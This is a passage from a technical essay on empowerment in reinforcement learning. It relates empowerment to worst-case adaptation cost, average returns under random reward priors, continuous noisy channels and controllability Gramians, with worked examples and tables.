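Empowerment does equal a worst case, but for someone trying to predict the agent. Suppose a forecaster knows the channel and must announce a probability for each outcome before the agent acts. Call this forecast q. If the agent then takes action a, the divergence D(p_a‖q) measures what the forecaster loses by not having known the action. Empowerment is the smallest loss that the forecaster can guarantee:

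E(s) = min over q of [ max over a of D(p_a‖q) ]

Information theorists call this the redundancy-capacity theorem, and Eysenbach and colleagues trace it to work by Gallager and Ryabko in 1979.

The goals built from the channel already supplied half of the proof, because no action diverges from q* by more than E(s). The forecaster can therefore keep the loss down to E(s) by announcing q*. To see that no forecast does better, average the losses over p*, the choice of actions that achieves capacity:

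Σ p*(a) D(p_a‖q) = E(s) + D(q*‖q)

The largest loss is at least as big as the average, and the last term is positive unless q equals q*. So every forecast other than q* has a larger worst-case loss.

The faulty light switch shows the trade-off. "Down" always leaves the lamp off, and "up" turns it on half the time. All losses are in bits.

| Forecast that the lamp is on | Loss if "down" | Loss if "up" | Worst case |
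|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 25% | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.415 |
| 20% | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |
| 10% | 0.152 | 0.737 | 0.737 |

The theorem comes from data compression. *Minimax Filtering via Relations between Information and Estimation* (2013) defines redundancy as how much longer a coded message is than the shortest average length possible for its source. Someone who records the output of a perfect drinks machine needs no bits if they know which button the agent pressed, and one bit per drink if they don't. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) gives the corresponding result for averages. If a forecaster knows how often the agent uses each action, but not which one it just took, the forecaster's average loss equals the mutual information. If the forecaster has to prepare for any action, the loss equals the capacity.

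Ji and colleagues interpret the theorem geometrically. If each outcome distribution is a point, then q* is the centre of the reachable set and empowerment is its radius, with KL divergence in place of ordinary distance. Every action that p* uses has an outcome distribution exactly one radius from the centre.

This centre is a distribution over outcomes, not a place, but states with a large radius often look central. In one of their grid worlds, a key at the top of a hallway lets the agent into more areas. An agent that maximises empowerment fetches the key and then goes to the middle of the room. Being in the middle without the key gives less empowerment because the agent controls fewer outcomes.

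No goal appears in any of this. The "adversary" is the agent itself, which might take whichever action the forecaster has prepared for least.

### Adapting to an adversary's reward

Eysenbach and colleagues connected this worst case to rewards. In their model, an agent starts with a policy that produces an outcome distribution q. (Their outcomes are states, weighted by how much discounted time the agent spends in each.) An adversary then picks a reward function r. The agent sees it and moves to a new distribution p, at a total cost of

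[best expected reward available − expected reward under p] + D(p‖q)

The part in brackets is *regret*, the reward that the agent misses by not behaving optimally. The divergence is the penalty for adapting. The agent chooses p to keep the sum of the two low, knowing that the adversary will choose r to make it high. By the theorem, the best starting distribution is q*, and its worst-case total is E(s), in nats. The agent starts from q* by drawing one of its skills at random, with the probabilities that achieve capacity, and following it.

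The proof begins with the agent's response. For a given r, the total is smallest when p(x) is proportional to q(x)e^r(x), so that the agent shifts probability towards outcomes with higher rewards. Substituting this p reduces the total to

best expected reward available − ln Σ q(x) e^r(x)

For any reachable distribution p⁺, the adversary can choose the reward r(x) = ln [p⁺(x)/q(x)]. The sum inside the logarithm then adds up the probabilities in p⁺, which gives 1, so the second term is zero. The expected reward under p⁺ is D(p⁺‖q). Eysenbach and colleagues show that no other reward function gives a larger total for the same p⁺, so the adversary picks the reachable distribution furthest from q, and the worst-case total is the largest D(p⁺‖q). Finding the q that minimises this total is the forecaster's problem again.

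The published proof overlooks that the agent may not be able to produce the distribution q(x)e^r(x), but the result still holds. Limiting the agent to reachable distributions can't lower the sum of its regret and its divergence from q. And the agent can always switch to the best reachable distribution for r, which leaves no regret and diverges from q no more than the farthest reachable distribution does.

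If the agent starts at q*, the worst rewards are the previous section's goals specific to each state's channel, now measured in nats. Under these goals, attainable utility equals empowerment, and so does the cost of adapting from q*.

Suppose the agent has four options, each of which always leads to its own outcome. The agent does best to start by choosing each option a quarter of the time. The adversary then makes one outcome far better than the rest, and the agent moves all its probability to that option, for a penalty of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. If the agent had started out favoring one option, some other option would have had a probability below a quarter, and the adversary would have picked that one, making the penalty larger. With n options, the agent should start uniformly, and the penalty is ln n.

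The uniform start is also hard to beat on most of the adversary's other choices. Another start saves 3 bits on an outcome only if it gives that outcome a probability of at least 8/n, which is possible for at most one outcome in eight. *Minimax Filtering* describes Merhav and Feder's general theorem that the code with the best worst case is also close to the best for most sources.

### Why more empowerment means a larger cost

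The theorem equates empowerment with a worst-case loss, so it doesn't show that an agent should seek empowerment. The loss is zero for an agent with one possible outcome, because it never has to adapt and has no better alternative to regret. The loss can reach 0.69 nats with two possible outcomes and 6.91 with a thousand. An agent that chose where to go by minimising this loss would therefore head for states with only one possible outcome.

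Regret compares the agent with the best it could do in its current state. A new option that is excellent for some goal raises that best, so it can increase regret even though the agent is no worse off. Using reward instead of regret doesn't make the interpretation work either, since an adversary with no limits could make every outcome in every state arbitrarily bad.

The theorem does show which mixture of behaviours an agent in a given state should start from if it knows nothing about the coming reward. Ji and colleagues measure adaptation differently, by the average reward of the best skill the agent already has.

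Even as advice on preparation, the theorem assumes an unusually capable learner. Eysenbach and colleagues show that the adaptation step is equivalent to one step of natural gradient descent, which here measures the size of a change by how much it alters the distribution of states the agent visits. The agent performs this step exactly, without collecting data or working out which changes to its policy would produce the new distribution. The researchers call this model of learning "somewhat unrealistic and idealized".

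*Task Adaptation from Skills* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) also objects to starting from the average of all skills, because practical methods usually pick one learned skill and improve it. The paper instead measures the divergence between the best policy for a reward and the nearest learned skill, and takes the worst case over rewards. If the agent has n options with certain outcomes and a skill for each, this worst-case divergence is zero for every n, because the agent already has the right skill, so the measure is no longer linked to empowerment.

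Their measure also shows that equally informative sets of skills can differ in usefulness. Sometimes several sets achieve the same maximum mutual information, but one contains two nearly identical skills and leaves other behaviours uncovered. They propose comparing sets by their least distinctive skill, and prove that under certain conditions a higher score goes with a lower bound on the worst-case cost.

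*Efficient Skill Discovery via Regret-Aware Optimization* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes skill learning as a game between an agent and a generator that proposes skills with high regret. But it estimates regret by how much the agent has just improved at a skill, assuming that such skills still have room to improve. This directs practice to skills where it helps and raised performance on unseen goals by about 15% in complex environments, though it doesn't guarantee anything about the worst goal.

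### When rewards have a limit

Like the goals built from the channel, the adversary's rewards can be minus infinity for some outcomes. Suppose instead that the best and worst outcomes can differ by at most L, where one unit of reward is worth one nat of adaptation. The agent can then keep its total cost to L or less by not adapting at all. For n certain options, the uniform start is still best, and the worst-case cost becomes

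ln [ n / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−L)) ]

This is close to ln n when L is much larger than ln n, and close to L when n is very large. The table applies the same model to the two drinks machines.

| State | Cost, L = 1 | Cost, L = 5 | Cost, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 certain outcomes | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 4 certain outcomes | 0.64 | 1.37 | 1.39 |
| 8 certain outcomes | 0.81 | 2.03 | 2.08 |
| 1,000 certain outcomes | 1.00 | 4.86 | 6.91 |
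| Machine A | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Machine B | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The last column is empowerment in nats. When results are certain, a limit compresses the differences between states but keeps their order. For the noisy machines, the limit can reverse the order. Machine B has the larger worst-case cost if L is below about 3.2, and machine A does if L is above that.

Machine A never delivers the wrong drink to an agent that presses the right button, so the adversary can make the wrong drink extremely bad without reducing the best expected reward available. This forces the agent to abandon the other button completely. When rewards are small, the agent adapts very little, and the cost is mostly the regret of still pressing both buttons equally often. Pressing both equally lowers the chance of the right drink from 88% to 50% on machine B, but only from 50% to 25% on machine A. So even as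 a measure of cost, empowerment describes the worst case only when the stakes can be arbitrarily high compared with the cost of adapting.

### The best policies that skills leave out

An agent could prepare for any reward by learning the best policy for each one in advance, but skills that maximise mutual information leave out some of these policies. Expected reward is a weighted sum of the outcome probabilities, so for any reward function, at least one corner of the reachable set is optimal, and every corner is optimal for some reward function. Each skill is a corner at the maximum distance from the centre, so a corner closer to the centre, like the fourth position on the dial, is never a skill.

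The same picture explains why a world with N states usually yields at most N distinct skills. The centre is a distribution over N states, which has N − 1 free numbers, and the radius is one more unknown. Each skill must lie exactly one radius from the centre, which gives one equation per skill. N equations generally determine all N unknowns, so another corner would satisfy its equation only by coincidence. There can also be fewer than N skills, and Eysenbach and colleagues show a three-state world with only two.

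Two obvious remedies also fell short. In one example, counting the agent's actions as part of the outcome still found only three of the six corners. Training a separate policy to repeat each possible combination of state and action missed the best policy for the simple goal of being in either of two states.

Yang and colleagues found a procedure that does reach every corner. It replaces KL divergence with Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest total movement of probability (amount times distance) needed to turn one distribution into another. Each new skill is the one furthest from every mixture of the earlier skills, so it is a new corner until none are left. But the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of states. Someone also has to decide how far apart any two outcomes are, which Yang and colleagues say may require a lot of prior knowledge.

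An agent with all these skills could pick an optimal one for any reward function, so it would have no regret even in the worst case. But its worst-case regret would be zero in a state with two options and in one with a thousand, so it wouldn't help the agent decide which state to be in.

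## What does empowerment guarantee about randomly drawn rewards?

Even if attainable utility isn't the same as empowerment for any fixed set of goals, an agent that seeks empowerment might still end up well placed to achieve most goals. The AI Empowerment Hypothesis of Salge and colleagues requires only this weaker link. They based it on simulations in which agents without a task balanced a pole or moved to the centre of a maze. They gave as an exception the case where someone wants the agent in a state with low empowerment, since an agent that maximises empowerment won't go there. They left open when empowerment helps with a task specified later.

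What empowerment guarantees depends on which tasks may come up and how often. Researchers have specified this by drawing the reward function at random, and have proved that more empowerment goes with a higher minimum for the average reward.

### People who act on a hidden reward

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) gave what they believe is the first formal link of this kind. In their setting, a robot helps a person without knowing what the person wants, by trying to maximise the person's empowerment.

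They assume that all ways of dividing a fixed total of reward among the states are equally likely, and shift the rewards so that they average zero. The person is "Boltzmann-rational", which means that they choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ). Here Q is the expected total reward after the action, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. Finally, every state must remain reachable. If the discount rate γ is close enough to 1, so that the distant future counts almost as much as the present, the theorem states that

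√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward

The average is over the possible reward functions. Effective empowerment here is the discounted sum over time of the mutual information between the person's current action and a later state. As before, it can be far below E(s). The guarantee also gets weaker as β rises, even though the person then makes fewer mistakes and collects more reward.

The proof begins with the very distant future, where the direct effects of any single action have faded. An action still provides information about that future because it hints at the person's reward function, which determines where they will spend their time. This information can't exceed what the action reveals about the reward function. An action reveals little about the reward function if the person chooses almost at random, which they do when all actions are worth nearly the same to them. So if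 actions provide a lot of information about the distant future, the person's choices make a real difference to their reward.

Empowerment is not supposed to measure this kind of link. Salge and colleagues define the channel by the effects of intervening on the action, to exclude common causes. In this limit, the reward function is a common cause of the action and the distant future. If a coin toss determined the action instead, the action would reveal nothing about the reward function or the distant future.

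There is also a gap in the last step of the proof. It compares the limits of the two sides as γ approaches 1, which doesn't settle which side is larger just below 1 if both limits are zero. Suppose a person sets a lamp on or off at every step, with β = 1 and γ = 0.99. Rewards are scaled so that a lifetime's total stays below 1, so "on" and "off" differ by at most 0.01 per step, and the person chooses almost at random. They collect about 0.0008 on average, which makes the right-hand side 0.0003. Each action determines the lamp for one step, or 1% of the discounted future, which provides 0.00005 nats. Over a discounted lifetime of 100 steps this adds up to 0.005 nats, and the square root is 0.07. The inequality fails here, and a higher γ makes the failure worse. The theorem therefore doesn't provide a guarantee for any particular horizon. (The experiments with simulated assistants in the same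 paper test the training method, not this inequality.)

### A minimum for the average return

Ji and colleagues prove a cleaner result about a single state. They give every outcome x its own independent Gaussian reward, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1/b(x). Here b is a baseline distribution over outcomes, normally uniform, so that in a world with N outcomes every reward has variance N. The agent sees the rewards and picks whichever of its skills has the highest expected return. Let J be that return, averaged over rewards. Then

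J ≥ I / (c√(2π))

where I is the mutual information between skills and outcomes in nats, and c is the largest value of ln(1+x)/√x, about 0.80. If the skills achieve the state's empowerment, the guaranteed return is about 0.34 per bit.

An agent that behaves the same way whatever the rewards are gets 0 on average, so J is entirely what the agent gains by adapting to them. An agent that can use any policy does at least as well as one limited to its skills, so the same lower bound applies to attainable utility under this prior.

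The proof first relates J to how much the skills differ. Let p(x) be the blend of outcomes the agent gets by choosing skills at random. For any rewards, the best skill earns at least as much as a particular skill z, and at least as much as the blend. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them. The average part comes to zero over many draws of the rewards, which leaves half the average gap. The gap is a sum of independent Gaussian rewards, each multiplied by p(x|z) − p(x), so it is itself Gaussian, with variance

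σ_z² = Σ [p(x|z) − p(x)]² / b(x)

A mean-zero Gaussian with standard deviation σ_z has an average absolute value of σ_z√(2/π). Half of this is σ_z/√(2π), so J is at least σ_z/√(2π) for every skill z. The root mean square of σ_z over the skills, σ, is no larger than the largest σ_z, so J is also at least σ/√(2π).

It remains to show that I is at most cσ. Let V(x) be the variance, across skills, of the ratio p(x|z)/p(x). A standard inequality limits the information that outcome x provides about the skill to ln(1 + V(x)), which is at most c√V(x) by the definition of c. Averaging over outcomes gives

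I ≤ c Σ p(x)√V(x)

Each term p(x)√V(x) is the standard deviation of p(x|z) across skills, and these terms add up to at most σ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Dividing by c√(2π) completes the proof.

For a working light switch, σ is 1, so the first step guarantees a return of 0.40. The true return is twice that, 0.80, because the proof only compares a skill with the blend, which lies halfway between the two skills. The second step lowers the guarantee to 0.34, because the switch's mutual information is 0.69 nats and the proof allows for 0.80 nats.

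### Why the variance depends on the number of outcomes

Giving each reward a variance of 1/b ensures that irrelevant detail doesn't change the result. Suppose we also record whether a fly is on the lamp's shade, which it is half the time. Each of the two outcomes splits into two, each half as likely. The baseline probabilities also halve, so the variance of each reward rises from 2 to 4, and the agent's returns have the same distribution as before. If every reward had a variance of 1, recording the fly would halve the variance of the returns, and the agent would seem to gain less from the same switch.

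However, adding a new outcome also raises the variance of all the rewards, even if the agent can't reach that outcome. The returns then rise although the agent can't do anything it couldn't do before.

Ji and colleagues tested how close the guarantee is to the true return in small simulated worlds. The guarantee becomes tighter as each action leads more reliably to its own outcome, and looser as the number of outcomes grows. The table gives values calculated from the definitions, for worlds that contain only the outcomes listed. In the "weak control" row, each of four actions leads to its own outcome 32.5% of the time and to each of the other three 22.5% of the time.

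| State | Information (nats) | Average return | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 certain outcomes | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| 4 certain outcomes | 1.39 | 2.06 | 0.69 |
| 8 certain outcomes | 2.08 | 4.03 | 1.03 |
| 100 certain outcomes | 4.61 | 25.1 | 2.28 |
| 4 outcomes, weak control | 0.014 | 0.21 | 0.007 |

When control is weak, the true return is almost thirty times the guaranteed return, for the same reason that log₂ Z far exceeds empowerment when a switch barely works.

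### Empowerment also sets a maximum

The forecaster's theorem gives a limit in the other direction. No outcome distribution the agent can bring about diverges from the central distribution q* by more than E(s). By Pinsker's inequality, two distributions that diverge by E nats differ by at most √(E/2) in the probability they give to any event. At best, then, the agent can move that much probability from the worst outcome to the best one, so that

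gain from adapting ≤ √(E/2) × average gap between best and worst reward

The gain is relative to an agent that always produces q*. For the state with weak control, the maximum is 0.35 and the true return is 0.21, so the maximum is much more informative than the minimum. The argument depends only on the gap between the best and worst rewards, so it holds for every distribution of goals. An agent with almost no empowerment gains almost nothing from learning its goal, unless that gap is very large.

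The two limits are far apart, so they rank very few pairs of states. In a world with four outcomes and Ji and colleagues' prior, empowerment is at most 2 bits. For the limits to guarantee that an agent in a state with 2 bits does better than an agent in another state, the other state must have less than 0.08 bits.

### Two certain targets or three uncertain ones

States with similar empowerment can therefore rank in either order by average return. In an example from Ji and colleagues, an agent in one state can choose between two targets and always reaches the one it chose. In the other state, it can choose among three targets, reaches the one it chose with probability 23/30 (about 77%), and otherwise lands on one of the other two. The first state has an empowerment of 1 bit and the second only 0.57 bits, but the average return is about 0.80 in the first and 0.95 in the second.

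This comparison is not quite fair because the baseline is uniform over each state's own targets, which gives the rewards a variance of 2 with two targets and 3 with three. The agent with three targets therefore benefits from larger rewards as well as from a third option. If both states belong to one world, the same prior should apply to both. With a variance of 1 everywhere, the returns are 0.564 for two targets and 0.550 for three. The two-target state, which has more empowerment, then also has the higher return.

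A slightly higher hit rate restores the reversal. Suppose the agent reaches the right one of the three targets with probability h, and each of the others with probability (1 − h)/2. Its expected return when it aims for the best target is

[h − (1 − h)/2] × best reward + (1 − h)/2 × sum of all three rewards

The sum averages zero, so only the first part matters. The average best of three independent Gaussian rewards is exactly 1.5 times the average best of two. Three targets are therefore better than two certain ones if the bracket exceeds 2/3, which requires a hit rate above 7/9, or 77.8%. The hit rate in the original example is just below this threshold.

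| State | Empowerment (bits) | Return, separate priors | Return, common prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two targets, always hit | 1 | 0.80 | 0.564 |
| Three targets, hit 77% of the time | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.550 |
| Three targets, hit 80% of the time | 0.66 | 1.03 | 0.592 |

With three targets, empowerment doesn't reach 1 bit until the hit rate is about 90%. At hit rates between roughly 78% and 90%, the state with less empowerment is better if both states are evaluated under the same prior. So Ji and colleagues are right that their bound doesn't rank states, although their own numbers depend on changing the prior.

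Such reversals are not rare. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues divided their 50,000 random states into 1,000 groups of 50 and ranked the states within each group. One of their scores always rises with Z, so it ranks states by attainable utility under uniform single-outcome goals. Its average rank correlation with empowerment (Kendall's τ) was 0.58, which means the two measures put about 21% of pairs in opposite orders. This is a favourable test for empowerment, because every outcome the agent can influence is also a possible goal.

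### If the agent wants to be in a particular place

For uniform single-outcome goals, the inequality E(s) ≤ log₂ Z implies that attainable utility is at least 2^E(s)/N, with E in bits. In *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*, Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026) prove upper and lower bounds for an agent that may not have learned the best policy for each goal.

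Suppose there are eight places, the agent's goal is equally likely to be any of them, and the agent's final position gives 2 bits of information about the goal. Then the agent reaches its goal between 50% and about 86% of the time. It succeeds half the time if the goals form four pairs and it always goes to the same place in a pair, whichever of the two is its goal. It succeeds about 86% of the time if its misses are random and equally likely to land on any of the other seven places.

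The lower bound requires the agent to be at least as likely to reach a goal when aiming for it as when aiming for another. Without this condition, an agent that always went to the place next to its goal would provide all 3 bits but never reach the goal.

The limits also hold only if the information is about the same thing as the goal. An agent may want to be somewhere at an exact time, to spend as much time there as possible, or to get there before a deadline. These goals can call for different behaviour. For example, an agent that has to cross a river can try to jump, which is quick but usually fails, or take a bridge, which is slow but safe.

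If the goal is to be in a place at an exact time, the agent's position at that time has to provide information about which skill it is using. Information from the whole route is not enough, because skills that take different routes to the same endpoint are perfectly distinguishable but give the agent no choice about where it ends up. For goals with a deadline, Modirshanechi and colleagues prove in general that an agent needs information to do better at a goal when pursuing it than when not, but they do not prove in general that information ensures success.

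An agent that learns skills in advance usually practises them all equally often, but its later goals may require some of them far more than others. Information about rarely needed skills then contributes little to the agent's success, which weakens the guarantee.

### Rewards that vary unevenly

Ji and colleagues' guarantee assumes that no outcome is more likely to matter than another and that the reward for one outcome reveals nothing about the reward for any other. They also show that, without these assumptions, the guarantee is multiplied by the smallest standard deviation among weighted combinations of the rewards, such as "on minus off" or "on plus off". Each combination is scaled so that its standard deviation under the original prior is 1.

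The working light switch shows how this affects the guarantee. In the table, the rewards for "on" and "off" still have a variance of 2, but they are correlated.

| Correlation between the two rewards | Average return | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.98 | 0.24 |

With a positive correlation, "on" and "off" tend to be worth similar amounts, so the agent's choice matters less. A negative correlation makes the choice matter more and raises the return, but it lowers the guarantee, because the rewards then vary least in their sum, which the switch can't affect. So a weak guarantee doesn't mean that the agent does badly. If the reward for even one outcome never varies, the formula guarantees nothing.

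In the worst case, the agent gains nothing. For any number K of skills and any total amount of variation in the rewards, Ji and colleagues construct a world where the skills provide γ ln K nats of information but the average return is zero. The agent starts in one state and moves straight to any of K destinations, where it stays. The rewards vary only in a direction that the choice of destination can't affect. For instance, every destination may have the same random reward. With γ = 0.9 and 1,024 destinations, the agent has 9 bits of information-theoretic control because it spends 90% of its discounted time at a destination of its choice, but it would do just as well with a single destination.

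The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose the rewards vary only at the three uncertain targets, and the two certain ones are always worth 0. An agent that maximises empowerment still chooses the two certain targets, so it earns no reward.

Whether equal and independent rewards are a sensible default depends on the tasks one expects. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) considers several priors for agents that must handle new tasks without further training, including independent Gaussian rewards ("white noise"), Gaussian rewards that vary smoothly across states, and goals of reaching particular places. The paper counts all of these as uninformative, so knowing nothing about the task isn't enough to choose one prior. It also warns that Gaussian priors that give every state some reward can lead an agent to represent only a very narrow range of features, and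 suggests that a mixture of priors could work best.

### What is left of the hypothesis

Ji and colleagues call their theorem a "partial answer" to Salge's hypothesis. They limit it to worlds with discrete states because it fails for smooth rewards in continuous ones. Within discrete worlds, the hypothesis holds best when actions have deterministic outcomes, since more empowerment is then always better if the outcomes' rewards are independent and identically distributed. When outcomes are uncertain, empowerment still guarantees some benefit, but the state with more empowerment is not always the better one. Even the guaranteed benefit can disappear if the rewards vary unevenly.

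Only the maximum holds for every prior. It gives an agent a reason to avoid states with almost no empowerment, where learning its goal would hardly help, unless such a state is itself likely to be rewarding. But it's no reason to prefer a state with 3 bits of empowerment to one with 2.

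## What changes when states are continuous?

Drinks and islands are separate outcomes, but a robot's position or a pendulum's angle is a real number, so two different outcomes can be arbitrarily close. Empowerment counts any two outcomes that an observer can tell apart as fully different, but under most goals, neighbouring outcomes are worth almost the same. This is why the guarantee for randomly drawn rewards doesn't extend to continuous states.

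### Infinitely many bits in a small space

Suppose an agent can set a slider anywhere on a one-metre scale, and the slider stays exactly where it is put. An observer who reads the scale to the nearest centimetre can distinguish about 100 settings, or 6.6 bits, and one who reads it to the nearest micrometre can distinguish a million, or 19.9 bits. The precision has no limit, so the channel's capacity is infinite. Salge and colleagues explain that, in general, a real number without noise can store any amount of information. A one-centimetre slider would also give the agent infinite empowerment, so the measure can't rank the two sliders.

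Limiting the agent to a finite list of actions makes empowerment finite but not more useful. Jung and colleagues point out that if every action leads to a distinct outcome, empowerment takes its maximum value, the logarithm of the number of actions. In a noiseless simulation with real numbers, actions nearly always lead to distinct outcomes, so almost every state gets the same score.

Attainable utility stays finite if the goals are smooth. If utility never changes by more than 1 per metre, the best position on the long slider is at most 1 better than the worst, and on the short slider at most 0.01 better. Without smoothness, attainable utility can be infinite too. If every point on the slider had its own independent Gumbel utility, the agent could pick the best of infinitely many draws. But someone with such a goal would value two almost identical positions completely differently.

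Ji and colleagues turn this contrast into two propositions. The first uses the previous section's world, where the agent moves straight to one of K destinations, so its skills provide γ log K of information. If the destinations form a continuum, one can divide them into any number of segments, so the information has no upper limit.

The second proposition puts all K destinations inside a ball of radius ε. The information is still γ log K, because it doesn't depend on where the destinations are. But any two destinations are at most 2ε apart, so a reward with a slope of at most 1 differs by at most 2ε between them. The agent collects this difference only for a share γ of the time, so the returns of any two skills differ by at most 2γε.

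For example, the 1,024 destinations that gave 9 bits with γ = 0.9 might all lie within one centimetre of a point. If the reward changes by at most 1 per metre, no skill can then be more than 0.018 better than another. With a million destinations in the same space, the information rises to about 18 bits, but the limit stays at 0.018.

This doesn't contradict the guarantee for discrete states, which assumes that each outcome has an independent reward. Smooth rewards violate that assumption, because the correlation between the rewards of two outcomes approaches 1 as the outcomes get closer. The harbour with three sunny islands had the same problem on a small scale.

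### Adding noise

Real systems have noise, which keeps empowerment finite. The usual model is a linear channel with Gaussian noise:

outcome = gain × action + noise

*Approximation of Empowerment in the Continuous Domain* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2012) uses this model to calculate empowerment faster. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) trains neural networks to estimate the gains from samples. The model also lets us compare empowerment and attainable utility exactly.

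Let g be the gain and σ² the variance of the noise. The agent's effort also needs a limit, since an agent that could push arbitrarily hard could space its outcomes so far apart that the noise wouldn't matter. Let the average squared action be at most P. The outcome then has a variance of at most g²P + σ². Among all distributions with a given variance v, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, ½ log₂(2πe v). (For continuous quantities, entropy uses densities instead of probabilities and can be negative, but differences between entropies still give mutual information.) Once one knows the action, only the noise is left, with entropy ½ log₂(2πe σ²). Subtracting this gives

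E = ½ log₂(1 + g²P/σ²)

With g = 1, P = 1 and σ² = 0.01, empowerment is 3.33 bits. Halving the standard deviation of the noise adds about one bit, so empowerment grows without limit as the noise disappears.

Suppose the agent's goal is a linear reward, w times the outcome, where w is drawn from a standard Gaussian. The agent takes the largest action it can in the direction that increases the reward. If P limits the square of every individual action, the agent's average return is 0.80 × g√P. The noise doesn't affect this average because it has mean zero and the reward is linear in the outcome.

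If the noise is the same in every state, both measures rise with the gain g, so they rank states identically. If the noise varies, they can disagree. Suppose one state has a gain of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, while another has a gain of 0.1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. Empowerment is about twice as high in the second state (6.64 bits instead of 3.33), but the average return is only a tenth as high (0.08 instead of 0.80). Ji and colleagues illustrate the same effect with skills whose outcomes move closer together while each skill becomes more precise.

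### Two directions

With two directions, the measures can disagree even if the noise is the same everywhere. We can compare a state in which both gains are 1 with a state in which the gains are 3 and 0.1, using P = 1 and a noise variance of 0.01 in each direction for both.

To reach capacity, the agent has to divide its power between the directions by *water-filling*. This works like pouring P units of water into a tank whose floor has height σ²/g² for each direction, so the floor is low where control is strong. The depth of the water above each part of the floor is the power that direction should get.

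In the first state, both floors are at 0.01, so each direction gets half the power and contributes ½ log₂ 51 bits, for a total of 5.67 bits. In the second state, the floors are at 0.001 and 1. The strong direction gets 99.94% of the power and contributes almost all of the 4.91 bits.

For the goals, let the reward be a weighted sum of the two coordinates, with independent standard Gaussian weights w₁ and w₂. With a squared action of at most P, the best return is

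√P × √(g₁²w₁² + g₂²w₂²)

On average this is 1.25 in the first state and 2.40 in the second. So the first state has more empowerment, but the agent can expect almost twice the return in the second.

The logarithm explains the difference. Two to the power of 5.67 is 51, so from the first state the agent can reach the equivalent of 51 distinguishable outcomes, like a grid with about seven positions in each direction. From the second state it can reach the equivalent of 30, nearly all along one line. A linear reward depends on how far the agent can go, and the line extends three times as far as the grid.

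The noise level even affects which state has more empowerment:

| | Gains 1 and 1 | Gains 3 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, noise variance 1 (bits) | 0.58 | 1.66 |
| Empowerment, noise variance 0.01 (bits) | 5.67 | 4.91 |
| Empowerment, noise variance 0.0001 (bits) | 12.29 | 10.57 |
| Average best return | 1.25 | 2.40 |

The two states swap places in the empowerment ranking at a noise variance of exactly 1/32, where both have log₂ 17, or 4.09 bits. When noise is high, the weak direction is useless, so the state with the strongest gain has more empowerment. A second usable direction adds more than a longer reach in the first when noise is low.

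### Volume, average and worst case

Control engineers use a matrix called the *controllability Gramian* to summarise how far a limited amount of energy can move a system. Each eigenvalue is the square of the distance that one unit of energy can move the system in the direction of the corresponding eigenvector. In the example, the eigenvalues are the squared gains, which are 1 and 1 for the first state and 9 and 0.01 for the second.

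*On Submodularity and Controllability in Complex Dynamical Networks* (Summers, Cortesi and Lygeros, 2014) describes several ways to turn this matrix into a single score. The logarithm of the determinant is related to the volume of the region that the system can reach with one unit of energy. The trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues, measures average controllability over all directions. The smallest eigenvalue measures controllability in the direction in which the system is hardest to move.

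| | Gains 1 and 1 | Gains 3 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Determinant | 1 | 0.09 |
| Area reachable with one unit of energy | 3.14 | 0.94 |
| Trace | 2 | 9.01 |
| Smallest eigenvalue | 1 | 0.01 |

Empowerment is closest to the determinant of the Gramian. *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby, 2017) expresses the empowerment of a linear system in terms of the log-determinant of the identity matrix plus the Gramian divided by the noise. When the noise is small, the identity matrix has little effect, and the difference in empowerment between two states approaches half the difference between the log-determinants of their Gramians. For the two states, that limit is 1.74 bits, and the difference is already 1.72 bits at a noise variance of 0.0001. The identity matrix does matter if the agent has no control in some direction, because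 the log-determinant of the Gramian is then minus infinity, while that direction adds nothing to empowerment.

The other two scores correspond to performance on linear goals. If P limits the squared action on average over the goals, so that the agent can save effort on goals with low stakes, its average return is exactly the square root of P times the trace. This gives 1.41 for the first state and 3.00 for the second. If an adversary picks the weights, with squares that add up to 1, the agent's return is the square root of P times the smallest eigenvalue, which gives 1 for the first state and 0.1 for the second. Empowerment with little noise therefore ranks these two states in the same order as worst-case return and in the opposite order to average return. Empowerment and worst-case return don't always agree, because doubling one gain and leaving the other alone can raise the volume without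 changing the worst case.

Engineers disagree about which score to use. Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo (2013), in *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks*, favour the smallest eigenvalue. In one of their examples, each node in a chain passes half its value on to the next, and an engineer controls only the first node. The standard yes-or-no test counts the chain as controllable. But if the chain has ten nodes, moving the last node by one unit takes 2¹⁸, or 262,144, units of energy. Pasqualetti and his colleagues warn that maximising the trace often leads to a poor choice of which nodes to control, because reaching some targets can then take an enormous amount of energy.

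*Heterogeneity of Central Nodes Explains the Benefits of Time-Varying Control* (2016) agrees that this is a major disadvantage in small networks, but considers the trace more realistic in large ones, since hardly anyone needs to control a large network in every direction. This is an argument about goals, because an engineer can ignore the other directions if they know which ones will matter. An engineer who doesn't know may want to plan for the worst case.

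### Someone has to choose the resolution

Empowerment depends on noise, so some has to be added to a noiseless simulation. Jung and colleagues add a small amount of Gaussian noise to the outcome and interpret it as the limited resolution of the agent's actions or sensors. That is a natural assumption for a physical robot, but in a simulation the researcher has to choose how much noise to add.

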